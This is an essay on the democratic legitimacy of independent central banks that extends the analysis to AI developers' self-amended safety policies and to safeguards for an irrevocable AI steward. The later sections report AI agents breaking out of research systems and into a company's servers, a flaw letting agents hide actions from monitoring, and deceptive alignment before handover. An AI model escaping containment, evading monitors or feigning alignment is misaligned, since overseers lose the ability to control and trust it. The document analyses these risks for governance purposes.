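A central bank can't avoid affecting who gets what, because even doing nothing takes from some people and gives to others. Letting unelected people make the choice is the part that needs justifying.

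### What the benign planner leaves out

Economists usually start with a problem, such as the inflation bias, and ask how a benign planner would solve it. Tucker contrasts this with constitutional theory, which starts from the danger that whoever holds power will use it oppressively. An economist would ask whether cutting inflation by 3 percentage points is worth the lost jobs, while a constitutional theorist would also ask who gave the bank this decision, what limits the bank, and who could take the decision away.

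These questions matter most when policy fails. Voters can replace a bad government without turning against the whole system of government, but they can't replace central bankers. Tucker therefore fears that central bankers' failures will slowly erode trust in that system unless people understand and accept the terms on which the bankers hold power.

In *Unelected Power*, Tucker (2018) proposes tests for whether a legislature should give a task to officials outside day-to-day politics. The tests are that the public broadly agrees on the goal, that politicians have trouble keeping their promises about it, and that the task does not involve big choices about basic values or who gets what. A review of the book in The American Interest, also titled *Unelected Power* (2018), lists another condition, that people confidently expect the officials' tools to work.

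Tucker argues that, after public debate, the legislature should set a clear goal that outsiders can check. A committee should make the decisions by one person, one vote, and publish the principles it follows. It should be open enough for the legislature to judge whether to keep, amend or repeal the arrangement. The law should also settle in advance what happens when a crisis pushes a central bank to the limits of its powers. For example, elected politicians might temporarily extend those powers.

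Expertise alone doesn't pass Tucker's tests for giving power to unelected officials, because experts could publish their advice and leave the decision to a minister. Plato thought knowledge was enough to justify his guardians' rule, but Tucker also requires a reason to keep the decision away from ministers. For central banks, the reason is that ministers can't be trusted to keep their promises about monetary policy.

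Tucker adds a constitutional reason, based on his view of money creation as a latent tax. English parliaments won the right to approve taxes centuries ago, and ministers who controlled money creation could tax without that approval. He concludes that ministers are the last people who should hold this power. An independent central bank prevents ministers from bypassing the legislature, which can still rewrite or end the bank's mandate.

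If parliament itself chose the 3 per cent target, the rate rise passes most of Tucker's tests. The difficult test is who gets what. Tucker argues that the legislature should settle any major distributive effects when it delegates. On this view, a parliament that votes for 3 per cent inflation also accepts that the bank will sometimes raise rates and that some people will lose their jobs.

The same decision is harder to defend in the United States, where Congress asked the Federal Reserve for stable prices and the Fed itself decided that this meant 2 per cent inflation. Tucker thinks the Fed should have consulted the public about that number instead of only discussing it privately with members of Congress.

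Central banks are even less accountable for their supervision of commercial banks. Supervisors say they can't publish what they know about a bank's condition, and their legal goals are often as vague as "safety and soundness". Parliament therefore can't judge their work until a bank has failed. Tucker calls this a "trust us" regime and thinks it is inconsistent with democratic values.

### Agents and trustees

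*Two Logics of Delegation* (Majone, 2001) distinguishes two kinds of official. An agent saves the government time and effort, and is useful to the extent that it does what the government would have done. A trustee makes the government's promises believable because it won't simply do what the government wants.

Suppose a central bank plans to raise interest rates, but the finance minister faces an election in six months and would rather it didn't. A bank acting as the minister's agent would leave rates alone, while one acting as a trustee would raise them anyway, and the minister's annoyance would be a sign that the arrangement was working. If the bank always gave way, unions would have no reason to trust it more than they trust the minister.

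Democracies need trustees because, as Majone (1998) points out in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, a legislature can't bind the one elected after it, so its promises are never quite safe. Delegating to independent officials makes those promises safer. But Majone also argues that politicians can't transfer their legitimacy along with their powers, because voters chose the politicians and not the officials.

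Majone would build accountability into the arrangement. Elected politicians set the officials' legal powers and goals and appoint them. The officials must give reasons for their decisions, and courts can check that they stay within the law. In this they resemble private trustees, who must follow the terms of the trust but need not obey the person who set it up. A court can remove a trustee who breaks those terms.

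Franchino (2002) tested Majone's distinction on 601 provisions of European law that gave powers to the European Commission. The provisions that seemed meant to make promises credible generally came with more legal constraints than those meant to save effort, which surprised Franchino. But it makes sense if a government that can't tell an official what to decide wants firmer limits on which matters the official may decide.

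The European Central Bank is the hardest case for Majone's remedy, because its terms are so difficult to change. In 1993 Germany's Constitutional Court approved the treaty that provided for the bank, partly on the ground that member states remained "lords of the Treaties" and had never given up the power to leave. Majone thought the states' consent was not enough, because European institutions sometimes have to protect citizens against their own governments and so need legitimacy that doesn't depend on those governments.

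### Freedom and the kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit defends the republican view that people are free if nobody has uncontrolled power over them, an ideal called non-domination. A slave with a kind master may never be beaten, but is still unfree because the master could order a beating at any time. By the same reasoning, central bankers can dominate the public even if they are kind.

In *Depoliticizing Democracy*, Pettit (2004) defends taking some decisions away from politicians because nobody should judge their own case, and politicians seeking re-election have a stake in electoral boundaries and interest rates. Pettit calls central banks the "outstanding example" of democracies acting on this principle.

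Pettit thinks the purpose of democracy is to make government act on considerations that everyone accepts as relevant to public decisions. Elections help by rewarding politicians who look for policies that such considerations support. But a majority or a well-connected elite can still push through policies that serve only itself, so people also need ways to challenge decisions. If the purpose of democracy were instead to carry out the people's collective will, giving power to unelected officials would compromise it.

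Pettit compares the public to a newspaper's editors. Sometimes they change an article, and sometimes the author expects their objections and changes it first. Even when they print an article untouched, they share responsibility for it because they could have stopped it.

A worker who loses a job because of a rate rise can demand reasons. "Inflation is hurting everyone on a fixed income" is a reason others could accept, but "higher rates will please the banks" is not. Challenging the decision effectively is harder. In May 2020 Germany's Constitutional Court upheld citizens' complaints that nobody had shown the European Central Bank's government bond purchases to be proportionate, given their side effects. The bank released documents, and the German parliament declared itself satisfied that summer.

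Workers can rarely go to court over an ordinary rate rise, and by the time they won, their jobs would be gone. Their main protection is what Pettit calls parliament's "hands-off" control, under which officials make each decision but parliament keeps ultimate control of the arrangement. His defence of central banks therefore depends on parliament being able to revoke that arrangement.

### How much does the mandate settle?

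Tucker's defence assumes that the legislature makes the big choices when it writes the mandate. In *Central Banks*, van 't Klooster (2025) argues that central bankers make most of them. They must turn a phrase such as "price stability" into a number, then choose a strategy, set the interest rate, and decide which assets to trade and with whom, making important choices at every step.

The rate rise shows how much this leaves open. A target of 3 per cent could be reached in one year or three. The faster course might raise unemployment to 6 per cent for a while, while the slower one might raise it only to 5 but leave savers with higher inflation for longer. The mandate doesn't specify the pace, so the bank chooses it.

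The people who make these choices come from a narrow group. Van 't Klooster cites the political scientist Christopher Adolph's study of twenty central banks from 1950 to 2000, in which 95 per cent of the central bankers were men and 47 per cent had spent their whole careers in finance or government. Those from finance preferred higher interest rates.

Looser policy also benefits some households more than others. After 2008 the Bank of England bought bonds to push down long-term interest rates. Its own researchers estimated that its policies made the poorest tenth of households about £3,000 richer and the wealthiest tenth about £350,000 richer. They found little change in relative measures of inequality, because the wealthiest households had far more to begin with.

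van 't Klooster doesn't conclude that central banks are undemocratic. No legislature could foresee every choice, and legislators have other things to do. Private banks also decide who gets credit, often with more serious consequences for the person who is refused, and nobody elected them either. How much to leave to officials is itself a political question, so a legislature may reasonably decide to leave them a lot.

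This is a better description of central banks than Tucker's, but it relies more on the legislature. If the mandate doesn't set the pace of disinflation, parliament's approval of the mandate can't count as approval of the extra unemployment. That approval has to come from parliament's continuing decision to leave the choice of pace to the bank.

### Power that goes out of use

The political theorist Leah Downey doubts that legislatures keep deciding to delegate monetary policy. Morris (2025), in *Against Increased Central Bank Independence in Australia*, cites her argument that economists' belief in the neutrality of monetary policy, meaning that it has no lasting effect on output or jobs, encouraged Congress to do nothing. Congress's power over monetary policy then atrophied. After leaving interest rates alone for decades, Congress may still have the legal right to change the arrangement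 but no longer know enough to do it well.

The editors in Pettit's example share responsibility for an article they chose not to change, but that claim is weaker if they have stopped reading the articles. Tucker has a similar worry about legislators. He doubts they could explain the economic theory behind most interest-rate formulas, but he expects they could explain an inflation target to a voter. He takes this as a reason to put the target, not the formula, into law.

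Delegation can also let both ministers and central bankers avoid blame. If a rate rise causes a recession, ministers can blame the bank, and the bank can reply that ministers spent too much. Van 't Klooster recalls that Milton Friedman read the Federal Reserve's annual reports from 1913 onwards and noticed that they described monetary policy as powerful in good years and very limited in depressions.

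Central banks often follow public opinion without formal instruction, though they can also stop doing so. The Fed joined an international network of central banks concerned with climate change after Joe Biden won the 2020 election, and left it three days before Donald Trump returned to office in 2025. Van 't Klooster raises the possibility that such responsiveness eases the conflict with democracy but, citing Downey, doubts that anything short of formal authorisation is enough.

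In *Our Money* (2024), Downey argues that legislatures should use their power over money regularly. If they did, a union bargaining over wages might allow for the chance that the next review would loosen the inflation target. Canada's experience suggests that regular reviews need not do much harm. Its government and central bank renewed their inflation target every five years from 2001 to 2021 and kept it at 2 per cent each time. But nobody in power seriously wanted a different target then, so no real dispute tested the reviews.

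### Australia keeps its override

Australia's government, like some others, can overrule its central bank on a single decision. If the treasurer, Australia's finance minister, objects to a rate rise, the two sides must first try to agree. If they fail, the bank gives the treasurer a written statement of its view. The treasurer can then ask the governor-general, who acts on ministers' advice, to order a different policy. The government must accept responsibility for that policy and put the order before both houses of parliament, along with its own explanation and the bank's statement.

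No government has ever used this power, which dates from 1959. In 2023 an official review recommended abolishing it, and the Labor government introduced a bill to do so. The Greens opposed the bill from the start, and the conservative opposition withdrew its support as an election approached, so the power survived.

Morris thinks parliament was right to keep it. She argues that central banks fail Tucker's test about who gets what, because they accept fewer jobs to hold down prices, which moves wealth from workers to owners of capital. The law gave the Australian bank goals that included full employment and a stable currency, and did not rank them. Yet the bank's 2021 report judged its performance on both prices and jobs by the inflation target alone.

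The claim about workers and capital is too simple, because the saver in the example may be a pensioner and inflation can also reduce what wages buy. But Morris is right that the balance between jobs and prices is political. She also proposes ways to make the bank's choice less painful, such as guaranteed public jobs for the unemployed and a compulsory saving scheme like the one John Maynard Keynes proposed in 1940. Compulsory saving would reduce spending during inflation without relying only on higher interest rates.

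Her evidence that the override improves decisions is mixed. Paul Keating, treasurer and later prime minister, says he once threatened to use it to make the bank raise rates, the opposite of what the inflation game predicts. In 1982 John Howard, then treasurer, wanted the bank to release some of the deposits that commercial banks had to keep with it, on condition that they lent the money to home buyers. The governor warned of "civil war". Howard announced the request anyway and raised the possibility of an override, and the bank gave in. His government was facing an election, which it lost the following March.

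Morris thinks such threats encourage discussion. But independence is supposed to stop governments from arranging cheap home loans before an election. The law requires the government to explain itself to parliament only if it uses the override, so a private threat avoids the publicity that is meant to prevent misuse of the power. The override also belongs to a minister, and Tucker wants to keep monetary policy out of ministers' hands.

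Abolishing the override would still have left the bank under democratic control, because parliament could have amended the law. The government would have lost only a quick way to change a single decision. The case for the override is therefore strongest in an emergency that can't wait for a new law.

### Who has the last word

The power to revoke can deter officials from misusing their position, but it would matter even if they were never tempted to. Suppose that the central bankers are honest and competent, explain every decision and always hit the 3 per cent inflation target. After a serious public debate, most voters come to think that the bank should bring inflation down more slowly and keep more people in work. The bankers have done nothing wrong, but the legislature still needs the power to change their mandate, as New Zealand's parliament did when it added employment to its central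 bank's goals.

Majone observed that no legislature can bind the next one. This is a weakness in economic policy, but it is also part of self-government. If a central bank's mandate were permanent, people would live under a goal chosen by an earlier generation, however well the bank pursued it. Because they can change the mandate, keeping it is partly their own choice, and they share responsibility for the jobs lost when interest rates rise. Dahl also connected responsibility to having a say. But people share this responsibility only if their legislature has the ability to change the mandate as well as the right.

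The power to revoke a central bank's independence can even help the bank keep its commitments. People who know they could end that independence may be more willing to tolerate a painful decision, and a government would then find the bank's independence harder to attack.

The remaining conflict depends largely on how fast the legislature can act. A slow procedure protects wage agreements already in force, as Persson and Tabellini pointed out, and voters who want a different target can still get it. Someone lending to the government for thirty years has no such protection and may ask for more interest, which is part of what the public pays to keep the final decision for itself.

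## What happens to rules that AI developers write for themselves?

A central bank needs its legislature to change its mandate. The companies that build the most capable AI models mostly write their own safety rules and can amend them without asking anyone. The companies' record since 2023 offers some evidence of how well promises hold when their author can change them. But they still answer to governments, staff and customers, so it isn't evidence about an AI steward with nobody above it.

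### A pledge to pause

Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It promised to put stricter safeguards in place if a model became able to do something dangerous, such as help people make biological weapons. The second version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), called this a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it did not have those measures in place.

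Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic now publishes safety goals and grades itself on them. It also reports on the risks of its models every three to six months, and outside experts must review these reports in some circumstances. In an appendix on competitors, Anthropic still promises to delay, but only while it has a significant lead.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Even a large laboratory trial on biological risks gave ambiguous results, and such trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Second, governments had moved more slowly on AI safety than the company had hoped. Third, no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND had judged that protecting a model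 from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

Anthropic was blunter about its rivals when it told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" as well as the lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's argument that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

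The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the change as Anthropic "basically giving up on hard commitments" in favour of arguments that Anthropic itself finds reasonable. He still thinks dropping a promise openly is better than silently breaking it later or rewriting the policy just before releasing a model.

### A broken promise or a change of mind?

Dropping a pledge is sometimes, but not always, a case of time inconsistency. As an example of time inconsistency, suppose a pledge to pause is worth 6 to a developer, because safety-minded researchers join the company and rivals copy its policy. Keeping the pledge will later lose the developer 5, so it is right to make the pledge. But when the time comes to pause, the researchers have joined and the rivals have published their policies, so the developer is better off by 5 if it breaks the pledge.

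Now suppose that a developer loses 3 by pausing if rivals pause too and 10 if they don't. If it expects rivals to follow, it will make the pledge, and it will drop the pledge when they don't. It would not have made the pledge if it had known how they would behave, so it has changed its mind because of new facts. The two cases differ in whether the developer would still have wanted to bind itself if it had known at the start what it knows now.

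Some of the evidence suggests a change of mind. Anthropic said it had always hoped other companies and governments would act too, and it had warned in earlier versions of the policy that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones. With that warning, the pledge was closer to a rule with an exception than to an absolute promise.

Other evidence fits time inconsistency better. Anthropic had already gained much of what the pledge could bring. Its main rivals, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice.

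Anthropic's public log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026) includes two cases in which the company relaxed a rule around the time that the rule began to matter. In May 2025, the month it first brought the safeguards for its third safety level into force, it narrowed that level's security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called this revision minor, and it may have been. On 10 February 2026 the company wrote in the log that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and two weeks later it replaced the policy.

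Anthropic's uncertainty about its tests explains less of the change to its promise than it seems to. Anthropic says that when it could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards anyway. This uncertainty made it harder to persuade other companies and governments, but did not stop Anthropic from keeping its promise. That leaves the disadvantage of pausing alone as the main reason, and nobody in 2023 could have been sure that rivals would pause.

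Better evidence would include company documents from 2023 showing what Anthropic expected its rivals to do. Another test is whether Anthropic would restore the old pledge if its rivals were bound by the same rule. The direction of later changes also matters, since a company that is only learning from experience should sometimes tighten rules to its own disadvantage. In April 2026 Anthropic let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant eventually to choose most of the company's board, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. That tightened the rules on scrutiny but not on pausing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect in July and was the ninth version in less than three years.

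### Enlightened absolutists

In *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), from his newsletter Free Systems, the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall argues that rules of this kind don't constrain their author at all. He was writing about another Anthropic document, the constitution that describes how Claude should behave. Under it, Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate power. But Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces the constitution, and could retrain Claude to believe that whatever the company does is ethical.

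Hall compares the company to Frederick the Great, the eighteenth-century king of Prussia who favoured religious tolerance and abolished torture, but whose successors were not bound to his values. Hall contrasts him with the English Crown after 1688, drawing on work by Douglass North and Barry Weingast. Kings had often broken the terms of their loans, so lenders charged them more. After 1688 the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change those terms. In return, Parliament funded the state. Parliament could also credibly threaten to remove the monarch, so each side had its own reasons to keep the bargain.

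Hall proposes that Anthropic begin with an outside board of five to seven members that it can't overrule. The board could delay a model's release by 90 days for independent review, either by its own vote or after a petition from employees. Hall answers the objection that rivals would overtake a company that restrained itself by suggesting that Anthropic promise to accept such a review once OpenAI and Google DeepMind do. Whether Anthropic agreed to make that promise would also show how far competition was the real obstacle. Hall advises Meta, which competes with Anthropic, though his proposal would apply to every developer.

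The best reply is that other people can deter a developer from changing a published rule. Anyone could compare the old and new versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy, and critics did so at once. Staff can leave and customers can go elsewhere. The consequences of repeal similarly protect a central bank whose law a simple majority could change. The freedom to amend a rule is also useful, because Anthropic wrote the first version when its models were little more than chat programs. Hall concedes that no outside body yet has the technical competence to judge the most advanced models.

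The reply shows that Hall overstates his case, since a rule constrains a developer somewhat if amending it harms the developer. But the harm to Anthropic seems to have been modest. Investors valued the company at $2 trillion on 19 November 2026, its first day of trading, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports, and later at around $1.3 trillion. They may never have cared about the pledge, but in that case they were never going to enforce it. As for flexibility, New Zealand's parliament has changed its central bank's goals several times, so a rule can adapt without being rewritten by the body it binds.

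### Pauses that no pledge required

Within months of Anthropic's decision, Anthropic and OpenAI were both slowing down voluntarily. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI also found preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it was developing, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in its own safety framework. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 18 August, gives these two developments as the reasons for the company's new measures.

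| Company | What it held back in 2026 | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| Anthropic, summer | Its riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, November | The early training of its next model | Six weeks |

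These measures took up computing power, time and staff. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that new monitoring added an estimated 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models it covered, and that OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold after the two weeks ended. OpenAI restarted it on 28 August. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that about 150 Anthropic product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work and had to meet set security criteria before returning.

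OpenAI paused frontier model training in September after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* describes how the company then set teams of AI agents to break out of its research systems. Some reached the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they had used, then resumed training on 1 October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

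Companies will sometimes hold back when no rule makes them. In August, OpenAI's boss, Sam Altman, said the whole field needed shared standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*. By November the company said it had paused at "real competitive cost" without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The pause counts against Anthropic's February argument that a careful developer can't reasonably stop alone.

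This evidence is limited because these pauses lasted days or weeks. A pause until a company could keep out the best state hackers might last years. The summer pauses also followed incidents that the companies would have had to respond to in some way. Amodei says that the November delay was a precaution and not a response to a security or safety risk, which makes it better evidence of voluntary restraint. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models at the same time, and said it would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones.

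Each company decided for itself when to stop, what to stop and when it was safe to start again. Outsiders could check only part of this. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

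Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee and co-founder of an AI standards nonprofit, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not "ad hoc decisions to slow down". The pauses were discretionary, like a teacher refusing a few late essays after she has abolished her deadline.

### An accord and a statute

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A company that breaks it would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger.

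Illinois's SB 315 also calls for outside audits, but makes them a legal requirement. A developer can't excuse itself from a statute by publishing a new version of its policy. A legislature can still change the statute, however, and Congress could override it along with other states' AI laws. Amodei opposes such an override, arguing in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that federal law should mainly be a floor that states can build on. He also recalls a 2025 attempt to block state rules without passing any federal ones.

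An audit is also only as demanding as its standard, so if a company writes its own, an auditor may confirm that the company follows its rules without asking whether the rules are any good. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic already has two documents, the Responsible Scaling Policy and one written to comply with a Californian law. He thinks companies could write risk reports that satisfy a law but reveal little.

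In September Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI then made the same promise. This somewhat supports Hall's view that the first company to accept outside scrutiny can pressure the rest. But Mowshowitz says that neither has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

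At the end of November both companies asked for rules that would bind everyone. Amodei proposed legislation with compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the pace of development. OpenAI called for limits on how far AI's intelligence may exceed people's and argued that shared standards would keep careful developers from falling behind, as Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* reports.

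A developer should want such a law if it dropped its pledge because rivals would not follow, but not if it merely wanted to avoid pausing. The companies' requests therefore support Anthropic's account of why it changed its policy, though not conclusively, because a company near the front may also gain from a law that slows everyone down, and endorsing general principles commits it to little. Anthropic's support will be stronger evidence when a bill contains specific limits that would delay one of its own models. It plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the same month it intends to begin training the model it delayed.

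## Which safeguards would bind an AI steward that nobody can revoke?

AI developers can rewrite their own safety rules, but a legislature could stop them, and their staff and customers could leave. Nobody could dismiss the kind of AI steward defined at the start, and perhaps nobody could leave it either. People would have to plan around its decisions, as unions and lenders plan around a central bank's, so they would need reason to believe what it says.

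### Nobody on the other side of the contract

McCallum's second objection to central bank contracts applies better to an AI steward that nobody can revoke than to any central bank. *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* treats a government and its central bank as one consolidated authority that nothing outside it can hold to its promises. Real governments and central banks are only partly consolidated, because they have different staff and interests, and coalition partners or voters may defend the bank. The people who set up an irrevocable steward can no longer act as a separate party, so the steward in effect both writes and carries out its own mandate.

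In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes made the same argument about kings and assemblies. Whoever can make a law can repeal it, so "he that is bound to himself only is not bound". Hobbes also considered putting the law above the sovereign. Someone would then have to judge and punish the sovereign, and that judge would become a new sovereign who also needed a judge. Hurwicz's chain of guards could end with the public because voters can remove officials, but the public can't revoke this steward.

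Hobbes assumed that anyone who can bind himself can also release himself. A king can't prevent himself from changing his mind, but engineers might build a steward that can't change its goals. Much of the optimism about AI stewards depends on this possibility.

Central banks offer no direct evidence about a steward that nobody can revoke. Wachtel quotes Friedman as doubting that any country has ever had a fully independent central bank. Parliament could revoke the Bank of England's charter even before the war, when the bank was privately owned.

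The steward would have one advantage over a central bank, whose promises can fail because the government takes its power back, as Turkey's president did. Today's AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf, have a similar weakness. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that if a commitment depends on modifying an agent so that it will take some action, the user can shut the agent down. Nobody could revoke or shut down the steward, so people relying on its promises would only have to worry about its own conduct.

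### What each safeguard needs

| Safeguard | What it needs | With nobody above the steward |
|---|---|---|
| Statute and courts | People who will carry out a ruling against the steward | Fails unless the steward depends on people who can refuse its orders |
| Appointment | Someone who can tell good candidates from bad ones | Works once, before the steward takes power |
| Fixed term | A successor, and someone who can make the steward leave | Fails |
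| Penalty contract | Someone who controls a thing the steward would mind losing | Fails, unless the designers build the penalty into its goals |
| Override | Someone who can put a different decision into effect | Works only if the steward chooses to obey |
| Public audience | People who can see a breach, tell one another and withhold something | Lasts as long as the steward needs them |
| Reputation | The same, and a steward that minds being distrusted | Can survive, under narrow conditions |
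| Revocation | The right and the ability to remove the steward | Absent by definition |

### Courts and the people who carry out orders

A court order has no effect unless people obey it. Judge Cobb's order kept Lisa Cook in her post because the people around her treated it as binding. Dragu and Polborn (2013), in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, model how a ruler's administrators can make him keep to the law. In their model, administrators may be punished for carrying out illegal orders once the ruler loses power, so they put less effort into those orders.

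Suppose a ruler values an illegal policy at 10 and a legal one at 6. If his administrators work at half effort on the illegal policy, it is worth only 5 to him, so he chooses the legal one. If machines carry out both policies in full, he chooses the illegal one.

An AI steward might run its own administration, in which case it would not need people to carry out its orders. If it did employ people, they would have little reason to fear later punishment, because nobody would expect its rule to end. Dragu and Polborn add that administrators face a coordination problem, so the same legal limits can work in one place and fail in another. Even a steward that needed people could therefore ignore the law if each of them expected the others to obey the steward.

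A human council supervising the steward would not be enough either. *Accessing the state*, a model of dictatorship, finds that institutions constrain a leader only when they change the distribution of power. A dictator who appoints members of the elite to high office gives them resources and supporters that eventually let them challenge him, so he has to keep sharing power. By the same logic, a council would restrain the steward only if its members controlled something the steward could not take from them, such as the steward's electricity supply. The steward would then no longer be entirely irrevocable.

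### Choosing the steward well

Rogoff's conservative central banker needs no outside enforcement, because the banker acts on his or her own preferences. Appointment is therefore the external safeguard that holds up best when nobody can revoke the steward. The designers choose the steward's aims while they still can, and those aims guide what it does afterward.

But they choose only once, so the public would have to live with a mistake for as long as the steward lasted. A government that appointed too strict a banker, by contrast, could choose a better one at the next vacancy.

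Designers would also find it hard to judge a candidate by its record. In Backus and Driffill's model, a policymaker who is tempted to inflate can imitate an honest one for years and stop only near the end of the game. A steward would reach the equivalent point when it becomes unrevocable, because from then on it has much less to lose. An honest steward and an imitator could therefore both behave well until the handover. Rost connects this to deceptive alignment, a concern in AI safety research, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims during evaluation and pursues others once it is in use.

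Developers could learn more about an AI candidate than a government can learn about a central banker. They could run it through thousands of simulated crises, though this would help only if the steward couldn't tell a simulated handover from a real one. According to Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), they might also design it so that supervisors could read its thoughts.

A fixed term fails for a simpler reason. Cincinnatus gave up the dictatorship among peers who expected him to, but a steward far more capable than anyone else would have no peers. Central bankers have long terms partly to make them patient, though the steward might not need a long term for that. *The Rationale for Independent Monetary Policy* (McCallum, 2010) explains that when a central bank loosens policy, output and employment start to rise within two or three months, while inflation follows after a year or two, so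 a more impatient policymaker will accept more inflation. A steward that didn't age or face elections could take the later effects fully into account.

### Penalties and overrides

Walsh's contract charges the central banker 4 for each point of inflation. The steward has no salary, but it might mind losing computing power, so someone who controlled its computers could take some away for each point. If nobody controls them, the designers would have to write the penalty into the steward's goals before it took power. The steward would then count each point of inflation as a loss of 4, and nobody would have to enforce the penalty.

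The designers would have to set the charge correctly the first time, because nobody could change it later. If the steward turned out not to have the temptation that the charge was meant to cancel, the charge would cause deflation every year.

An override works only if someone can put a different decision into effect. In Lohmann's model, the threat of an override is enough to change the banker's decision, but only because the government could carry it out. If the government had only the legal power to override, the banker would ignore the threat. An AI steward might obey an override that nobody could enforce, but only because of the restraint that the override was supposed to guarantee.

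People may not use an override even when it works. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes how an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing both people on board. The operators had a minute to overrule the system and decided to trust it. People might trust a steward even more after it had been right for years, and stop checking its decisions long before they lost the power to change them.

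### Would the steward mind being distrusted?

Reputation is more promising, because in Barro and Gordon's repeated game nobody has to stand above the policymaker. But their policymaker shares the public's whole loss. A steward might count only part of the cost of distrust, and the inflation game can show how much it would have to count. The extension below is an original illustration, not a published model:

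steward's loss = ½aπ² − bπ + s·bπᵉ

As before, π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, and a and b are 1 and 4. The last term is the loss caused by distrust. If people expect high inflation, they demand higher wages, and employment falls unless inflation is as high as they expected. s is the share of this loss that the steward counts. At s = 1 the formula is the public's loss from the original game, while a steward with s = 0 ignores what people expect.

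In any single year the steward does best by delivering 4 per cent, whatever s is. If people believe a promise of zero inflation, breaking it brings a gain of 8. Suppose people then expect 4 per cent for ever, as in Barro and Gordon's version with permanent distrust. The steward's loss in each later year is 16s − 8, when it could have been zero. With a discount factor δ, the promise holds if

(16s − 8) × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 8

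which simplifies to s ≥ 1/(2δ). At δ = 0.9 the steward has to count at least 0.56 of the cost of distrust. The condition is the same for any values of a and b.

| Share of the cost it counts, s | Gain from breaking a promise of zero | Cost of each later year of distrust | Total cost, counted today | Does zero hold? | Lowest inflation it could credibly promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 72 | Yes | 0% |
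| 0.75 | 8 | 4 | 36 | Yes | 0% |
| 0.56 | 8 | 0.9 | 8 | Just | 0% |
| 0.5 | 8 | 0 | 0 | No | 0.4% |
| 0.25 | 8 | −4 | −36 | No | 2.2% |
| 0 | 8 | −8 | −72 | No | 4% |

The negative costs in the last two rows are gains. A steward that counts less than half of the cost prefers fully expected inflation of 4 per cent to fully expected inflation of zero, so permanent distrust of this kind doesn't punish it. Patience is the steward's clearest advantage over a minister, but it helps only if the steward already cares enough about what distrust does to people. Even if δ were 1, so that the steward cared as much about the distant future as about today, s would have to be at least a half for this punishment to restrain it. A harsher punishment could lower that threshold, but people would have to expect more than 4 per cent inflation for a while and the steward would have to deliver it, and nobody is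 there to organise that.

A benevolent steward has s = 1 and passes easily. Its promise of zero inflation would hold even if it cared only half as much about next year as about this one. Benevolence was part of the problem in the flood plain example, but in the repeated game it makes reputation effective, because people can see what the steward did last year and act on it.

### When people can't see a breach, or can't respond to it

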